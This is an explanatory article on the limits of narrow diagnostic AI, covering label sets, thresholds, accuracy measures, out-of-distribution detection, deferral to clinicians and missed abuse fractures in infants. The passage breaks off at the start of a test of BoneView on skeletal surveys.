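# Conditions that diagnostic AI was not trained to recognise, and the clinician's duty to catch them

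## What narrow diagnostic systems are and what lies outside their scope

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes medical data about a patient, such as an X-ray, a photograph of the retina or a heart tracing, and returns a finding. Most products are narrow diagnostic systems, which developers train to detect a fixed list of conditions from one kind of input. For example, fracture tools mark broken bones on X-rays, and retinal tools detect the eye damage that diabetes causes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for sale in the United States. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, counted 952 AI-enabled devices on its register as of November 2024, three-quarters of them in radiology. By the end of 2025 the register had grown to 1,430.

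Patients may have conditions that are not on these lists. A person with a painful arm may have a fracture, a bone tumour or an infection, and even a straightforward fracture may have been caused by a partner twisting the arm. A fracture tool can report the fracture, but the clinician has to recognise the tumour, the infection or the abuse. A confident output, or even a correct one, can make it look as though nothing is left to find.

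### Labels, scores and thresholds

Developers start with a large set of past cases and label each one with the answer they want the software to reproduce. For a fracture tool, radiologists mark every break on the X-rays and label those without a break "no fracture". A program with millions of adjustable numbers then makes a prediction for each X-ray. The training procedure measures how far the prediction is from the label and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the program can score X-rays that were not in the training set. Toma and Yusupov (2026) point out in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that the final numbers encode statistical associations across a population, not an understanding of how a disease works.

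Diagnostic software can name only the findings on a fixed list, called its label set. For RBfracture, a Danish product, the trial protocol *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* lists fractures, dislocations, fluid in the knee or elbow joint, a mixture of fat and blood in the knee, and breaks around an artificial joint. Bone tumours, bone infection and rickets are not on the list. If a film shows a tumour in an unbroken bone, "no fracture" is a correct result, because the software does not check for tumours.

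The software first computes a score for each label, usually between 0 and 1. The developers choose a decision threshold, the score above which the software reports a finding. BoneView, a French fracture-detection tool, has two thresholds. According to the FDA's clearance summary (2023), a score above the higher threshold puts a solid box on the image and the result "FRACT" in the report. A score between the two thresholds produces a dotted box and "DOUBT FRACT". If there is no box, the result is "NO FRACT".

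Makers set different confidence thresholds. In *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection*, Altmann-Schneider, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran BoneView, RBfracture and Milvue Suite on 3,414 X-rays of injured children in Zurich. "Doubt" began at a confidence of 50 per cent in BoneView and 10 per cent in Milvue Suite, so the same word can indicate quite different degrees of suspicion.

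### Measures of accuracy

Four measures recur in the evidence on these tools. Suppose a fracture tool is used on 1,000 patients in an emergency department, 200 of whom have a fracture, and on 1,000 patients in a general practice, 10 of whom have one.

| | Emergency department | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture, flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Fracture, missed | 20 | 1 |
| No fracture, flagged | 80 | 99 |
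| No fracture, cleared | 720 | 891 |
| Sensitivity | 180 of 200 = 90% | 9 of 10 = 90% |
| Specificity | 720 of 800 = 90% | 891 of 990 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260 = 69% | 9 of 108 = 8% |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Both are the same in the two places, but positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, falls from 69 to 8 per cent because fractures are rarer in the general practice. For the same reason, most alarms from any tool aimed at a rare condition are false unless its specificity is extremely high.

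AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated from the scores before anyone sets a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two patients with fractures score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without score 0.6 and 0.1, the fracture patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

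Raising the threshold for flagging a finding reduces false positives but increases missed findings. In the maker's test of BoneView on 8,918 adult X-rays, the higher threshold lowered sensitivity from 92.8 to 84.1 per cent and raised specificity from 81.1 to 93.2 per cent. Altmann-Schneider and colleagues tested RBfracture on children's elbows and found that sensitivity fell from 87.5 to 72.8 per cent when they stopped counting "doubt" as a fracture, while the positive predictive value rose from 86.1 to 98.1 per cent. Averages can also hide poor performance on particular body parts, such as adult ribs, where BoneView's sensitivity at the higher threshold was 48.8 per cent.

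All of these figures measure performance on the label set. A fracture test scores a tool as correct if it reports no fracture on a film that shows a tumour but no break, or if it detects a break caused by a partner's blow. Altmann-Schneider and colleagues left out fractures highly specific for abuse, so their results do not show how the three tools perform on those injuries.

### Training scope and intended use

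A system's training scope is the range of conditions, patients and kinds of input in the data it learned from. Its intended use is the purpose, patients and inputs for which it has been cleared or certified. In *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) asks makers to specify what the system does, which patients it is for, who will use it and in what setting. Clinicians can find this information in the maker's instructions for use, which also cover the system's tested performance and limits.

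A case can fall within a tool's training scope but outside its intended use, or the reverse. BoneView's training data covered ages 0 to 109, but its US clearance starts at age 2, and for the ribs, spine, pelvis, hip and femur it covers only patients over 21. An infant is therefore nominally within the training scope but outside the intended use. The clearance follows the testing, as the maker's study of young patients covered ages 2 to 21. The MHRA gives an invented example of the reverse, in which a maker describes an eye tool as suitable for "patients with diabetes" but trained it only on data from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. A 25-year-old with type 1 diabetes fits the description but is unlike anyone in the data. The MHRA's remedy is to narrow the description.

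Many descriptions give the clinician little to check against. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that 565 of 948 FDA statements of use (59.6 per cent) did not mention age, and that only 42 devices had labelling specifically for patients under 18. Under the British guidance, if the maker does not state a population, it counts as the widest possible one, which puts the burden of proof on the maker but does not mean that anyone tested the device on infants.

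The instructions for LumineticsCore, a retinal tool, are more explicit. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* restricts it to adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage it detects. Anyone who reports blurred vision or floaters is excluded. The tool accepts photographs from only one model of camera. The maker warns that it does not screen for glaucoma, although people with diabetes may be at higher risk of it.

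Warnings of this sort work only if someone reads them. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants in a February 2026 workshop on language-model products thought disclaimers alone were too weak and wanted technical barriers to stop devices being used outside their purpose. Some narrow systems already have such barriers. A bone-age tool in the study *Beyond chronological age* rejects any child under 3, and BoneView returns "NOT AVAILABLE" for images it identifies as outside its indications. These barriers can act only on information in the file. A retinal photograph does not record whether the patient has noticed floaters, so a member of staff has to ask.

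### Four ways a case can lie outside scope

Engineers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from the data a system learned from. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sorts such inputs into images unrelated to the task, incorrectly prepared images, and images missing from the training data because of how the data were selected, such as those of an unseen disease. A slightly different division is more useful to clinicians, and it needs a category that a classification of images cannot include.

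The disease may be missing from the tool's label set, as when a child's leg X-ray shows a bone tumour but the tool has labels only for injuries. Cao and colleagues imitated this situation by training chest X-ray software on ten findings and holding back four others, including collapsed lung and enlarged heart. A classifier can describe an X-ray only with the labels it has, which is one reason it can return a confident score when the X-ray shows a condition outside those labels.

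The training data may also lack a certain kind of patient, as when a tool that learned from adults is given an infant's X-ray. Children are scarce in the public image collections that much research software depends on. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Hua, Heller and colleagues (2025) found about 4,600 children among 489,000 patients, just under 1 per cent, although children make up 22 per cent of the US population. They also trained software on adult chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart. When they ran it on healthy children under 11, it gave more false alarms the younger the child was. Cao and colleagues grouped children's X-rays with badly prepared images. The difference matters to clinicians because they can retake a blurred X-ray, but an infant's X-ray has nothing wrong with it.

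The software may be unable to read an image properly because it is the wrong kind, such as a chest film sent to a limb tool, a side view in place of a frontal one, or a photograph from the wrong camera. Staff who look at the image have a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

Finally, the decisive fact may be missing from the software's input. Suppose a 35-year-old woman has a broken forearm, and her partner answers every question for her. Her X-ray is sharp, her age and the body part fall within the software's intended use, the training data contain thousands of similar films, and the software correctly marks the break. By every accuracy measure, it has succeeded. But if her partner broke the arm, "forearm fracture" is an incomplete diagnosis, and she may go home with the person who injured her. The partner's behaviour is a contextual cue, a fact that bears on the diagnosis but lies outside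 the system's input. An alarm for unusual images would not help because the image is ordinary, and a better fracture detector would give the same answer. Software with a different input, such as years of medical records, might in principle detect a pattern of injuries that no single film shows, but only if someone had recorded the earlier injuries.

### Diagnostic scope

Weissman, Zwaan and Bell (2024), in *Diagnostic scope*, provide terms for describing the mismatch between the diagnoses a tool covers and the conditions patients have. A differential diagnosis is a doctor's list of possible diagnoses for one patient; the diagnostic scope is the corresponding range for a whole clinic, specialty or region. The true scope contains every diagnosis possible in that setting. The considered scope contains those that clinicians and patients consider, which may differ between the two groups. The observed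 scope contains the diagnoses that are recorded, whether or not they are correct. A diagnostic tool also has its own scope, which may not match the true scope of the setting where a hospital installs it.

Software trained on medical records learns from the observed scope, so it reproduces the records' omissions. In some parts of the world, a parasitic roundworm causes nearly a quarter of cases of pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Doctors in most of the United States would not think of it, and American records may contain no cases for a tool to learn from. More recent data do not always solve the problem. In an example from Weissman and colleagues, software updated with records from the first months of a pandemic may miss the same diagnoses that doctors missed then.

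The same reasoning applies to partner violence. Where clinicians seldom ask about it, few records name it, and a developer who wanted to add it to a label set would find true cases recorded as ordinary falls. The patient, however, often knows the cause even though the clinician hasn't considered it. Weissman and colleagues recommend listening closely to patients for this kind of discrepancy, but a clinician can't do that when the partner does all the talking.

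It is hard to say how much the available tools leave uncovered. The true scope of diagnosis is a theoretical construct, and the standard catalogue of 71,932 diagnostic codes is too unwieldy to use at the bedside. Toma and Yusupov estimate that full coverage would take 50,000 to 150,000 separate classifiers and that cleared devices cover less than 1 per cent of the need. The estimate depends on counting each subtype, stage of severity, patient group and type of equipment as a separate task; their conservative count is 4,500 to 18,750. The percentage is therefore uncertain, but even the lowest count is several times the number of devices on the FDA's register, many of which do not diagnose anything.

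### The roles a tool may have

When the software acts as a second reader, it marks findings on a copy of the image, and the clinician weighs them against their own reading. BoneView is cleared for a variant in which the marks are available while the clinician reads. In the maker's study, 24 readers judged 480 adult cases with and without the software. With it, their sensitivity rose from 64.8 to 75.2 per cent and their specificity from 90.6 to 95.6 per cent. The readers had to decide whether there was a fracture and where, so the study could not show whether the marks drew their attention away from anything else.

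Triage software changes the order in which radiologists read scans. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that move scans with signs of bleeding in the skull, a clot in the lung or a collapsed lung up the radiologist's list. A radiologist still reads every scan, but a patient whose emergency the software was not trained to detect keeps an ordinary place in the queue while flagged cases move ahead.

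A stand-alone system produces its result without a clinician interpreting the image. LumineticsCore works this way in primary care, according to *FDA permits marketing of LumineticsCore* by its maker, Digital Diagnostics. Since no specialist need look at the photograph, protection against other eye diseases depends on the instructions for use. Under these, staff should send patients for separate glaucoma checks and tell them to report new symptoms to an eye-care provider at once.

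Makers and regulators usually name the clinician as the safeguard because the clinician can question and examine the patient and learn facts that the software never receives. The US rule for fracture software also leaves the main diagnostic and treatment decisions to the clinical user, who therefore has to act on those facts.

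## Why a model does not notice an unfamiliar case, and how well warning methods work

When a disease is outside its label set, a diagnostic model is "forced to assign one of the predefined labels", as Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*. Depending on how the software turns the model's scores into a result, the clinician sees either a confident wrong label or a report with nothing on it. Engineers have developed detectors to flag unfamiliar images before the model classifies them. These detectors usually flag images of the wrong organ, but they are much less reliable with an unseen disease.

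### How weak evidence becomes a confident answer

Many classifiers have to choose one label from their list. The software first computes a raw score for each label, which can be any positive or negative number, and then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The usual conversion is the softmax formula:

share of label i = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here z₁ to zₙ are the raw scores, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Suppose a tool has three labels and receives two images.

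| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 4, 1, 0 | −4, −7, −8 |
| Exponentials | 54.60, 2.72, 1.00 | 0.0183, 0.0009, 0.0003 |
| Sum of exponentials | 58.32 | 0.0196 |
| Softmax share of the first label | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Logarithm of the sum | 4.07 | −3.93 |

The first label gets 93.6 per cent for both images, although the evidence for it is strong in image 1 and the evidence for all three labels is weak in image 2. Each score for image 2 is 8 lower than the matching score for image 1. Subtracting 8 from every score shrinks all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the softmax result depends only on the gaps between scores. A share of 93.6 per cent therefore means that the first label fits much better than the other two, but all three may fit badly. Training does not correct this, because every training image has one of the listed labels, so it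 never penalises confidence on any other kind of image.

Real software can do worse than this example. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to name the instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. When it labelled a familiar image "grasper", the average softmax share was 79 per cent. On images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs, which it had never seen, the average for "grasper" rose to 94 per cent. Another of their classifiers used brain scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people. Its outputs for "cognitively normal" were nearly the same on scans with stroke damage as on familiar scans.

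Chest X-ray software often has a different design, because one patient can have several findings at once. The software gives each finding its own raw score, z, converts it with the formula 1 / [1 + exp(−z)], and compares the result with a threshold to decide whether the finding is present. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for such software that applied a threshold of 0.5 to every label. Suppose an X-ray shows a disease that is not on the list, and the raw scores for three listed findings are −3, −4 and −5. The formula converts these to 4.7, 1.8 and 0.7 per cent, all far below the threshold, so the report reads as "no abnormality".

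Some label sets include a label for normal scans. *Integrating Unimodal and Vision-Language Representations in Latent Space* (Tran, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 labels for chest X-rays. The most common, "No Finding", applies to a third of the studies. Software that uses such a list may give a high score for normality when the patient has an unlisted disease. The clinician might then miss the error, because the report contains no odd label to question.

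Newer software can score findings that it never saw in training if someone supplies their names. Dong and colleagues tested this with 30 familiar findings and six withheld from training, including goitre, enlarged lymph nodes and curvature of the spine. The winning team's AUROC fell from 0.93 on the familiar findings to 0.81 on the new ones, and the runner-up's fell from 0.92 to 0.67. The winner ranked the new findings fairly well but had trouble turning the ranking into decisions. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1, dropped from 0.35 to 0.12 at the fixed threshold. The teams also knew which six findings to look for, and such software still does not report a disease that nobody has named.

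### How detectors measure unfamiliarity

An out-of-distribution detector runs alongside the diagnostic software. It gives each image a familiarity score and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. Developers usually fit the detector to familiar images alone, because they cannot collect every kind of unfamiliar one. Kahya and colleagues follow a common convention by setting the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass, which means the other 5 per cent set off false alarms.

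The simplest detector uses the top softmax share as its score. In the worked example, it gives both images the same score, 93.6 per cent.

The energy method uses the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, shown in the last row of the table. This is 4.07 for image 1 and −3.93 for image 2, so a threshold of 0 would pass the first and flag the second. (Engineers call the negative of this number the energy, so familiar images have low energy.) The method works only if unfamiliar images produce low raw scores, but the images of robotic instruments did not. On those images, the detectors that relied on the classifier's outputs had an average AUROC of 0.34. A value below 0.5 means they usually rated familiar images as stranger than unfamiliar ones.

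Other detectors use an earlier stage of the computation. Before the network scores any label, it reduces the image to a list of several hundred numbers, called features, which describe the image's shapes and textures. A detector can measure how far a new image's features are from those of the training images.

One such measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, in *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe how to fit it. The developer calculates the average feature list μ of the training images and a table Σ, the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance of a new image x is then

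d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

In effect, this measures distance in standard deviations. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated feature has a standard deviation of 10. An image 5 units from the average on the first feature has a distance of 5, which is very unusual, while an image 5 units from the average on the second has a distance of only 0.5. The formula also gives a larger distance to unusual combinations, such as when two features that normally rise together move in opposite directions.

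A nearest-neighbour detector compares the new image with individual training images and averages the distances to the closest few. This helps when the familiar images form separate clusters, because an image halfway between two clusters may lie close to the overall average but far from every training image. Doorenbos and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to find the two nearest neighbours, and let the detector update itself on unlabelled images as they arrived. On chest X-rays its AUROC, averaged over ten updates, was 0.91, against 0.85 for the plain Mahalanobis distance. In this test the familiar images were all healthy and any disease counted as unfamiliar. A diagnostic tool has the harder task of telling an unlisted disease from the diseases on its list.

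Normalising flows estimate how common a given set of features is among familiar images. A flow is a chain of reversible steps that reshapes the training features into a standard bell curve, for which the density at any point is easy to calculate. For example, if a single feature follows a bell curve centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the step z = (x − 10) / 2 turns it into a standard bell curve. A value of 12 becomes 1, where the curve's density is 0.24, and a value of 20 becomes 5, where it is about 0.0000015. Both densities must be halved to correct for the change of scale, which leaves their ratio the same. A value of 20 is therefore about 160,000 times less common than a value of 12, and the detector flags it.

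Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, built a flow from four chained blocks, each of which leaves some features unchanged and uses them to calculate how far to stretch and shift the rest. Simon and Briassouli (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation with β-VAE and Likelihood Regret*, warn that likelihood can be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, which is a known weakness of flows. Lotfi and colleagues tried to avoid this by applying the flow to features instead of pixels, because pixel densities often reflect superficial properties of an image.

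### Unseen diseases and changed equipment

Test results depend heavily on what the researchers count as unfamiliar. Images unrelated to the task are among the easiest to detect. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of photographs of the outer eye, or chest X-rays, that enter a retinal workflow by mistake. Detectors can be very good at catching such images. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99 per cent accuracy for one detector, but the test set was 50 brain scans and 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical images, and it included no brain scan showing a disease the model was not trained to recognise.

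A new scanner or hospital is a different problem from a new disease. If the scanner has changed, the patient's condition may still be one the software was trained to recognise, and its diagnosis may still be right, so staff need to check whether the software works on the new equipment. If the disease is new to the software, it cannot give the diagnosis the patient needs. Benchmarks often mix the two problems because researchers tend to take examples of the unfamiliar disease from another hospital's collection. A detector can then score well by recognising that hospital's equipment.

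Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 14 collections of tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans. On unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, the average AUROC was 0.53 for top softmax, 0.49 for energy, 0.72 for nearest neighbours and 0.79 for the Mahalanobis distance. One version of the Mahalanobis method reached 0.96 by adding up distances from every layer of the network, but they warn that this result may be misleading. The detector separated the images almost perfectly when the cell type, species, scanner and institution had all changed, but performed much worse when only the cell type had changed. The layers it uses include the early ones, which respond to edges and colours, and these vary with the equipment.

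Four more studies allow a rough comparison between changed images and unseen diseases. Lotfi and colleagues built a collection of scans, MedOOD, around software that grades brain tumours on one type of MRI scan. The unfamiliar scans included other scan types, other organs, and brains with stroke, multiple sclerosis or no disease.

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested software that compares an image with written descriptions of each label and applies softmax to the similarities. The eye software, for example, had descriptions of healthy retinas and diabetic retinopathy. The paper tested it on two unseen diseases, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, and on wide-field photographs from a different kind of camera.

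Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, studied software that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. The software drew a tumour on almost 90 per cent of scans from patients who had something else. Their detector takes the features around each supposed tumour and passes them to a random forest, a set of 1,000 decision trees that vote. Unlike the methods above, it learns from examples of unfamiliar scans, and as few as 20 are enough. Guha Roy and colleagues at Google took a similar approach in dermatology in 2022. They included rare diseases when training a classifier of skin conditions so that it could flag other diseases that were not in its training data.

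Kahya and colleagues used tissue slides and treated the two most common lung cancers as the familiar diseases. Their detector compares a slide with a reference for each of the two cancers, which combines a written description with one example slide. It outperformed 40 other methods.

| Study | Familiar images | AUROC, changed image or body part | AUROC, unseen disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues | Brain tumours on one type of MRI | 0.94 (other scan types), 1.00 (other organs) | 0.68 |
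| Ju and colleagues, eyes | Healthy, diabetic retinopathy | 0.88 (other camera) | 0.74 |
| Ju and colleagues, chest | Healthy, pneumonia on X-ray | 0.84 (CT scans) | 0.78 |
| Ju and colleagues, tissue | Benign lung tissue, one lung cancer | 0.57 (colon tissue) | 0.70 |
| Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan | Lung tumours on CT | 1.00 (abdominal scans) | 0.91 |
| Kahya and colleagues | Two common lung cancers | 1.00 (other tissue stain) | 0.87 |

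The figures for Ju and colleagues are the best results from any method in each category. In five of the six rows, the detectors were worse at unseen diseases than at changed images. The exception is lung tissue, where neither result was good. The gap matters because staff can often spot a wrong image themselves and need a warning most for unseen diseases.

MedOOD shows how a high overall score can hide poor results on some kinds of unfamiliar scan. The flow's overall AUROC was 0.846, compared with 0.466 for top softmax. But 750 of the 2,059 unfamiliar scans were ordinary tumour scans that the researchers had deliberately spoiled, for example by adding noise or simulating movement, and another 230 showed the abdomen or lower spine. The flow's AUROC was 0.59 on scans with stroke damage and 0.60 on tumour scans from sub-Saharan Africa, where the disease was familiar but the patients and the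 image quality were not.

The best results for unseen diseases also call for some caution. The 0.91 for lung CT comes from the stricter test, in which Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan withheld each kind of unfamiliar scan from training in turn. When the detector had trained on examples of the same disease, it reached 0.96 for clots in the lung and 0.93 for suspected but unconfirmed COVID-19. Under the stricter test, with the threshold set to pass 95 per cent of lung-cancer scans, it also passed 26 per cent of the clot scans and 43 per cent of the suspected COVID-19 scans. The scans for each disease came from separate public collections, so differences in equipment may have helped the detector here too. Kahya and colleagues reported scores above 0.97 for non-cancerous lung conditions, but those slides also came from a different collection.

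No method is best on every set of images. Lotfi and colleagues also tested a set of very small images, on which top softmax had an AUROC of 0.86 and the Mahalanobis distance only 0.65, the reverse of their order on MedOOD. Detectors can even miss everyday photographs. With one set of descriptions, the chest software that Ju and colleagues tested had an AUROC of about 0.13 on such photographs, because it confidently put nearly all of them into one category. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a published ranking which detector will work with its own software and patients.

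Data other than images present the same difficulty. In a doctoral thesis from Amsterdam, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) tested detectors on tables of clinical data. The detectors caught the obvious cases but struggled with subtler ones. The thesis also examined software for intensive care and for predicting falls, and both made worse predictions for patients unlike those in the training data.

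### Why most alarms are false

Rarity lowers the positive predictive value of these detectors too. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 scans through its software and 10 of them are out of scope. A detector that catches 80 per cent of these and gives a false alarm on 20 per cent of the rest will flag 8 of the 10 and 198 of the other 990. About 4 per cent of the alarms (8 of 206) are correct, and 2 out-of-scope scans get no warning.

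Even if the detector still caught 80 per cent of unfamiliar scans while passing 95 per cent of familiar ones, it would raise about 58 alarms, of which 8 would be right. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1 per cent. Current detectors are a long way from this on difficult cases. When Lotfi and colleagues set their threshold to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar scans in MedOOD, 68 per cent of the familiar ones also set off an alarm. In the hospital above, that would mean about 670 false alarms and nine or ten true ones.

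Whether this is acceptable depends on how much work an alarm adds. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, an alarm may add only a few seconds, but staff who see 25 false alarms for each true one have good reason to stop checking them carefully. If the software works without a radiologist, each alarm requires an extra reading, and 206 extra readings per 1,000 scans reduce the saving.

### Handing the case to a human

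A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. In the simplest arrangement, the software withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces this idea, called selective prediction, to work by Chow in 1970. *MPD²-Router* (2026) points out that the system should also consider whether a human is likely to do better. Methods that weigh both the software's confidence and the human's likely performance are called learning to defer.

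Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested deferral to radiologists on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help. They left the diagnostic software unchanged and trained a second program, the router, to choose for each finding whether to accept the software's answer, pass the case to a radiologist, or pass it on with the software's answer included. Accuracy was 92.0 per cent for the software alone, 91.9 per cent for the radiologists and 92.3 per cent for radiologists with AI help. The router reached 97.5 per cent while passing 38 per cent of cases to radiologists. A conventional router, which could not pass on the software's answer, stayed at 92.0 per cent.

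A router that received only the name of the finding, with nothing from the X-ray itself, also reached 97.5 per cent, and adding general image features made it worse. The gain therefore came from learning which findings to leave to the software and which to leave to people, not from recognising unfamiliar images. The router also covered only the 14 findings that the software could name, so it could not defer a case because of any other finding.

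Another possible signal is the confidence that a chat-style model reports when asked. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight models whether slices from brain MRI scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how sure they were. The 3,888 slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and from healthy volunteers. For the glioma patients, the researchers used the correct answers to test every possible confidence threshold. No threshold, for any model, isolated a group of answers with an error rate of 5 per cent or less. When they allowed 10 per cent, one model could keep its answers for 24 per cent of the slices, and the others for 2.5 per cent at most. MedGemma-4B, a model that Google adapted for medicine, reported an average confidence of 95 per cent but missed more than half of the abnormal slices.

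Testing only on healthy volunteers could have hidden the problem, because a model that rarely reports a tumour is nearly always right about them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an error rate below 20 per cent on their scans without deferring any, but it found only 4 per cent of the abnormal slices in the glioma patients. A hospital that checked the confidence threshold only on healthy people would have favoured one of the models least able to find tumours.

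Deferral also works only if the person who receives the case reads it well. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2025) in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians who had no model.

### When the image is familiar and the diagnosis is incomplete

All of these methods depend on something unusual in the input, and the X-ray of a woman whose partner broke her forearm may contain nothing unusual. Suppose another woman has the same break from slipping on ice. If the two X-rays look the same, the model will compute the same features, softmax shares, energy, distances and density for both. Any threshold will then flag both X-rays or neither, and almost certainly neither, because the injury is so common.

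More training data or a better formula would not change this. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an assault caused the fracture, once the software has the image, are

odds before the image × (probability of this image after an assault / probability of this image after a fall)

If the image is equally likely after either event, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Some fractures may be more typical of assault, in which case the fraction is above 1 and software could in principle learn the pattern, but it would need a new label and training cases with a reliably recorded cause. An alarm for unfamiliar images would not reliably detect such a pattern, because it may also be common in the training data.

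Better detectors and deferral systems can make the assault harder to notice. A detector that recognises ordinary films more accurately will pass this film, which looks ordinary, more reliably. A system that defers only difficult images would not send a clear forearm fracture to a radiologist, so a radiologist might never read the film alongside the patient's earlier injuries. An alarm on every forearm fracture would include the woman whose partner struck her, but it would amount to a rule that staff ask every such patient how the injury happened, which a hospital can adopt without a detector.

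## Accuracy tests on cases the software was not built for

Most evidence on finished products comes from diagnostic accuracy studies, which compare a tool's answers with the correct ones in a set of patients. These studies usually cover only the conditions the tool was built to find. A few researchers have tested tools on other cases, and the clearest example is fractures caused by child abuse. BoneView finds about nine in ten limb fractures in older children, but it found fewer than half of the fractures in a group of babies examined for suspected abuse.

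### What an accuracy study measures

Researchers collect past cases, establish the right answer for each, run the software and count how often its answers match the right ones, which are called the reference standard. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025) based the reference standard on the reports of two experienced children's radiologists, later X-rays and check-ups, and the surgeon's findings if the child had an operation.

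The choice of cases can affect a test's result as much as the software does. Ziegner and colleagues excluded X-rays taken for reasons other than injury, such as a bone infection. That is reasonable in a test of fracture software, but it means the accuracy figures do not cover children with infected bones, who may come to the same emergency department with the same leg pain.

Sensitivity also depends on whether a study counts fractures or children. If a baby has five fractures and the tool marks four of them, its sensitivity is 80 per cent when counted by fracture. When counted by child, it is 100 per cent if one correct mark is enough, and zero if the tool has to find every fracture.

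Testing software on its own also does not show what a clinician would do with the output. Pape, Deffaa and colleagues (2025), in *Small lesion–high risk*, place such tests at the second level of a published scale of evidence, below studies of human readers and of patients' health. They did not calculate a positive predictive value for their own test because they had deliberately collected rare fractures.

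### Fractures caused by abuse

*Developing an artificial intelligence tool for detecting fractures of child abuse* (Evans, Chanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6.9 per cent of children in the United Kingdom have suffered physical abuse. Up to 55 per cent of physically abused children have fractures, and children under one are the most vulnerable to inflicted fractures. Children who go home unprotected have a 15 to 50 per cent risk of further abuse, and up to 10 per cent of them die.

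Some of these injuries are hard to see on an X-ray. A classic metaphyseal fracture runs through the newly formed bone at the end of a long bone, next to the growth plate. It usually results from someone pulling, twisting or shaking a baby's limb. It may look like a tiny chip at the corner of the bone or a thin curved rim, while the rest of the bone looks normal. Rib fractures in babies often result from an adult squeezing the chest. A fresh crack can be almost invisible because the ribs overlap one another, the heart and the liver. It is easier to see after a week or two, when new bone forms around it. An X-ray can strongly suggest abuse, but doctors also have to judge whether the carers' account explains the injury.

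When doctors suspect child abuse, they order a skeletal survey, a set of about 20 X-rays covering the whole skeleton. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommends that two radiologists review each survey within 24 hours, to reduce the chance of missing a fracture. Both should have at least six months of specialist training in children's radiology, including experience of suspected abuse. Many hospitals cannot meet this standard. Evans and colleagues cite a survey in which only 52 per cent of UK departments had a children's radiologist, and an audit at one specialist centre where radiologists reported 75 per cent of surveys on time. They suggest software could act as the first reader.

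The available products were not designed for this job. In March 2023 BoneView became the first tool with FDA clearance to detect limb fractures in children over two, but younger children are at greatest risk. *Artificial intelligence-guided distal radius fracture detection on plain radiographs* describes BoneView 2.5.1, a version used in Europe that also covers the chest, the pelvis and part of the spine, and marks localised bone abnormalities. Its lower age limit is still two.

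### BoneView on 16 skeletal surveys

Evans and colleagues first tested BoneView as sold, and its maker, Gleamer, was not involved. Amaka Offiah, a children's radiologist with 20 years' experience, chose 16 surveys from a Sheffield hospital to include a mixture of fracture types and sites. The babies' median age was 2.4 months. Offiah used only X-rays where the original report was convincing or later images had confirmed the injury.

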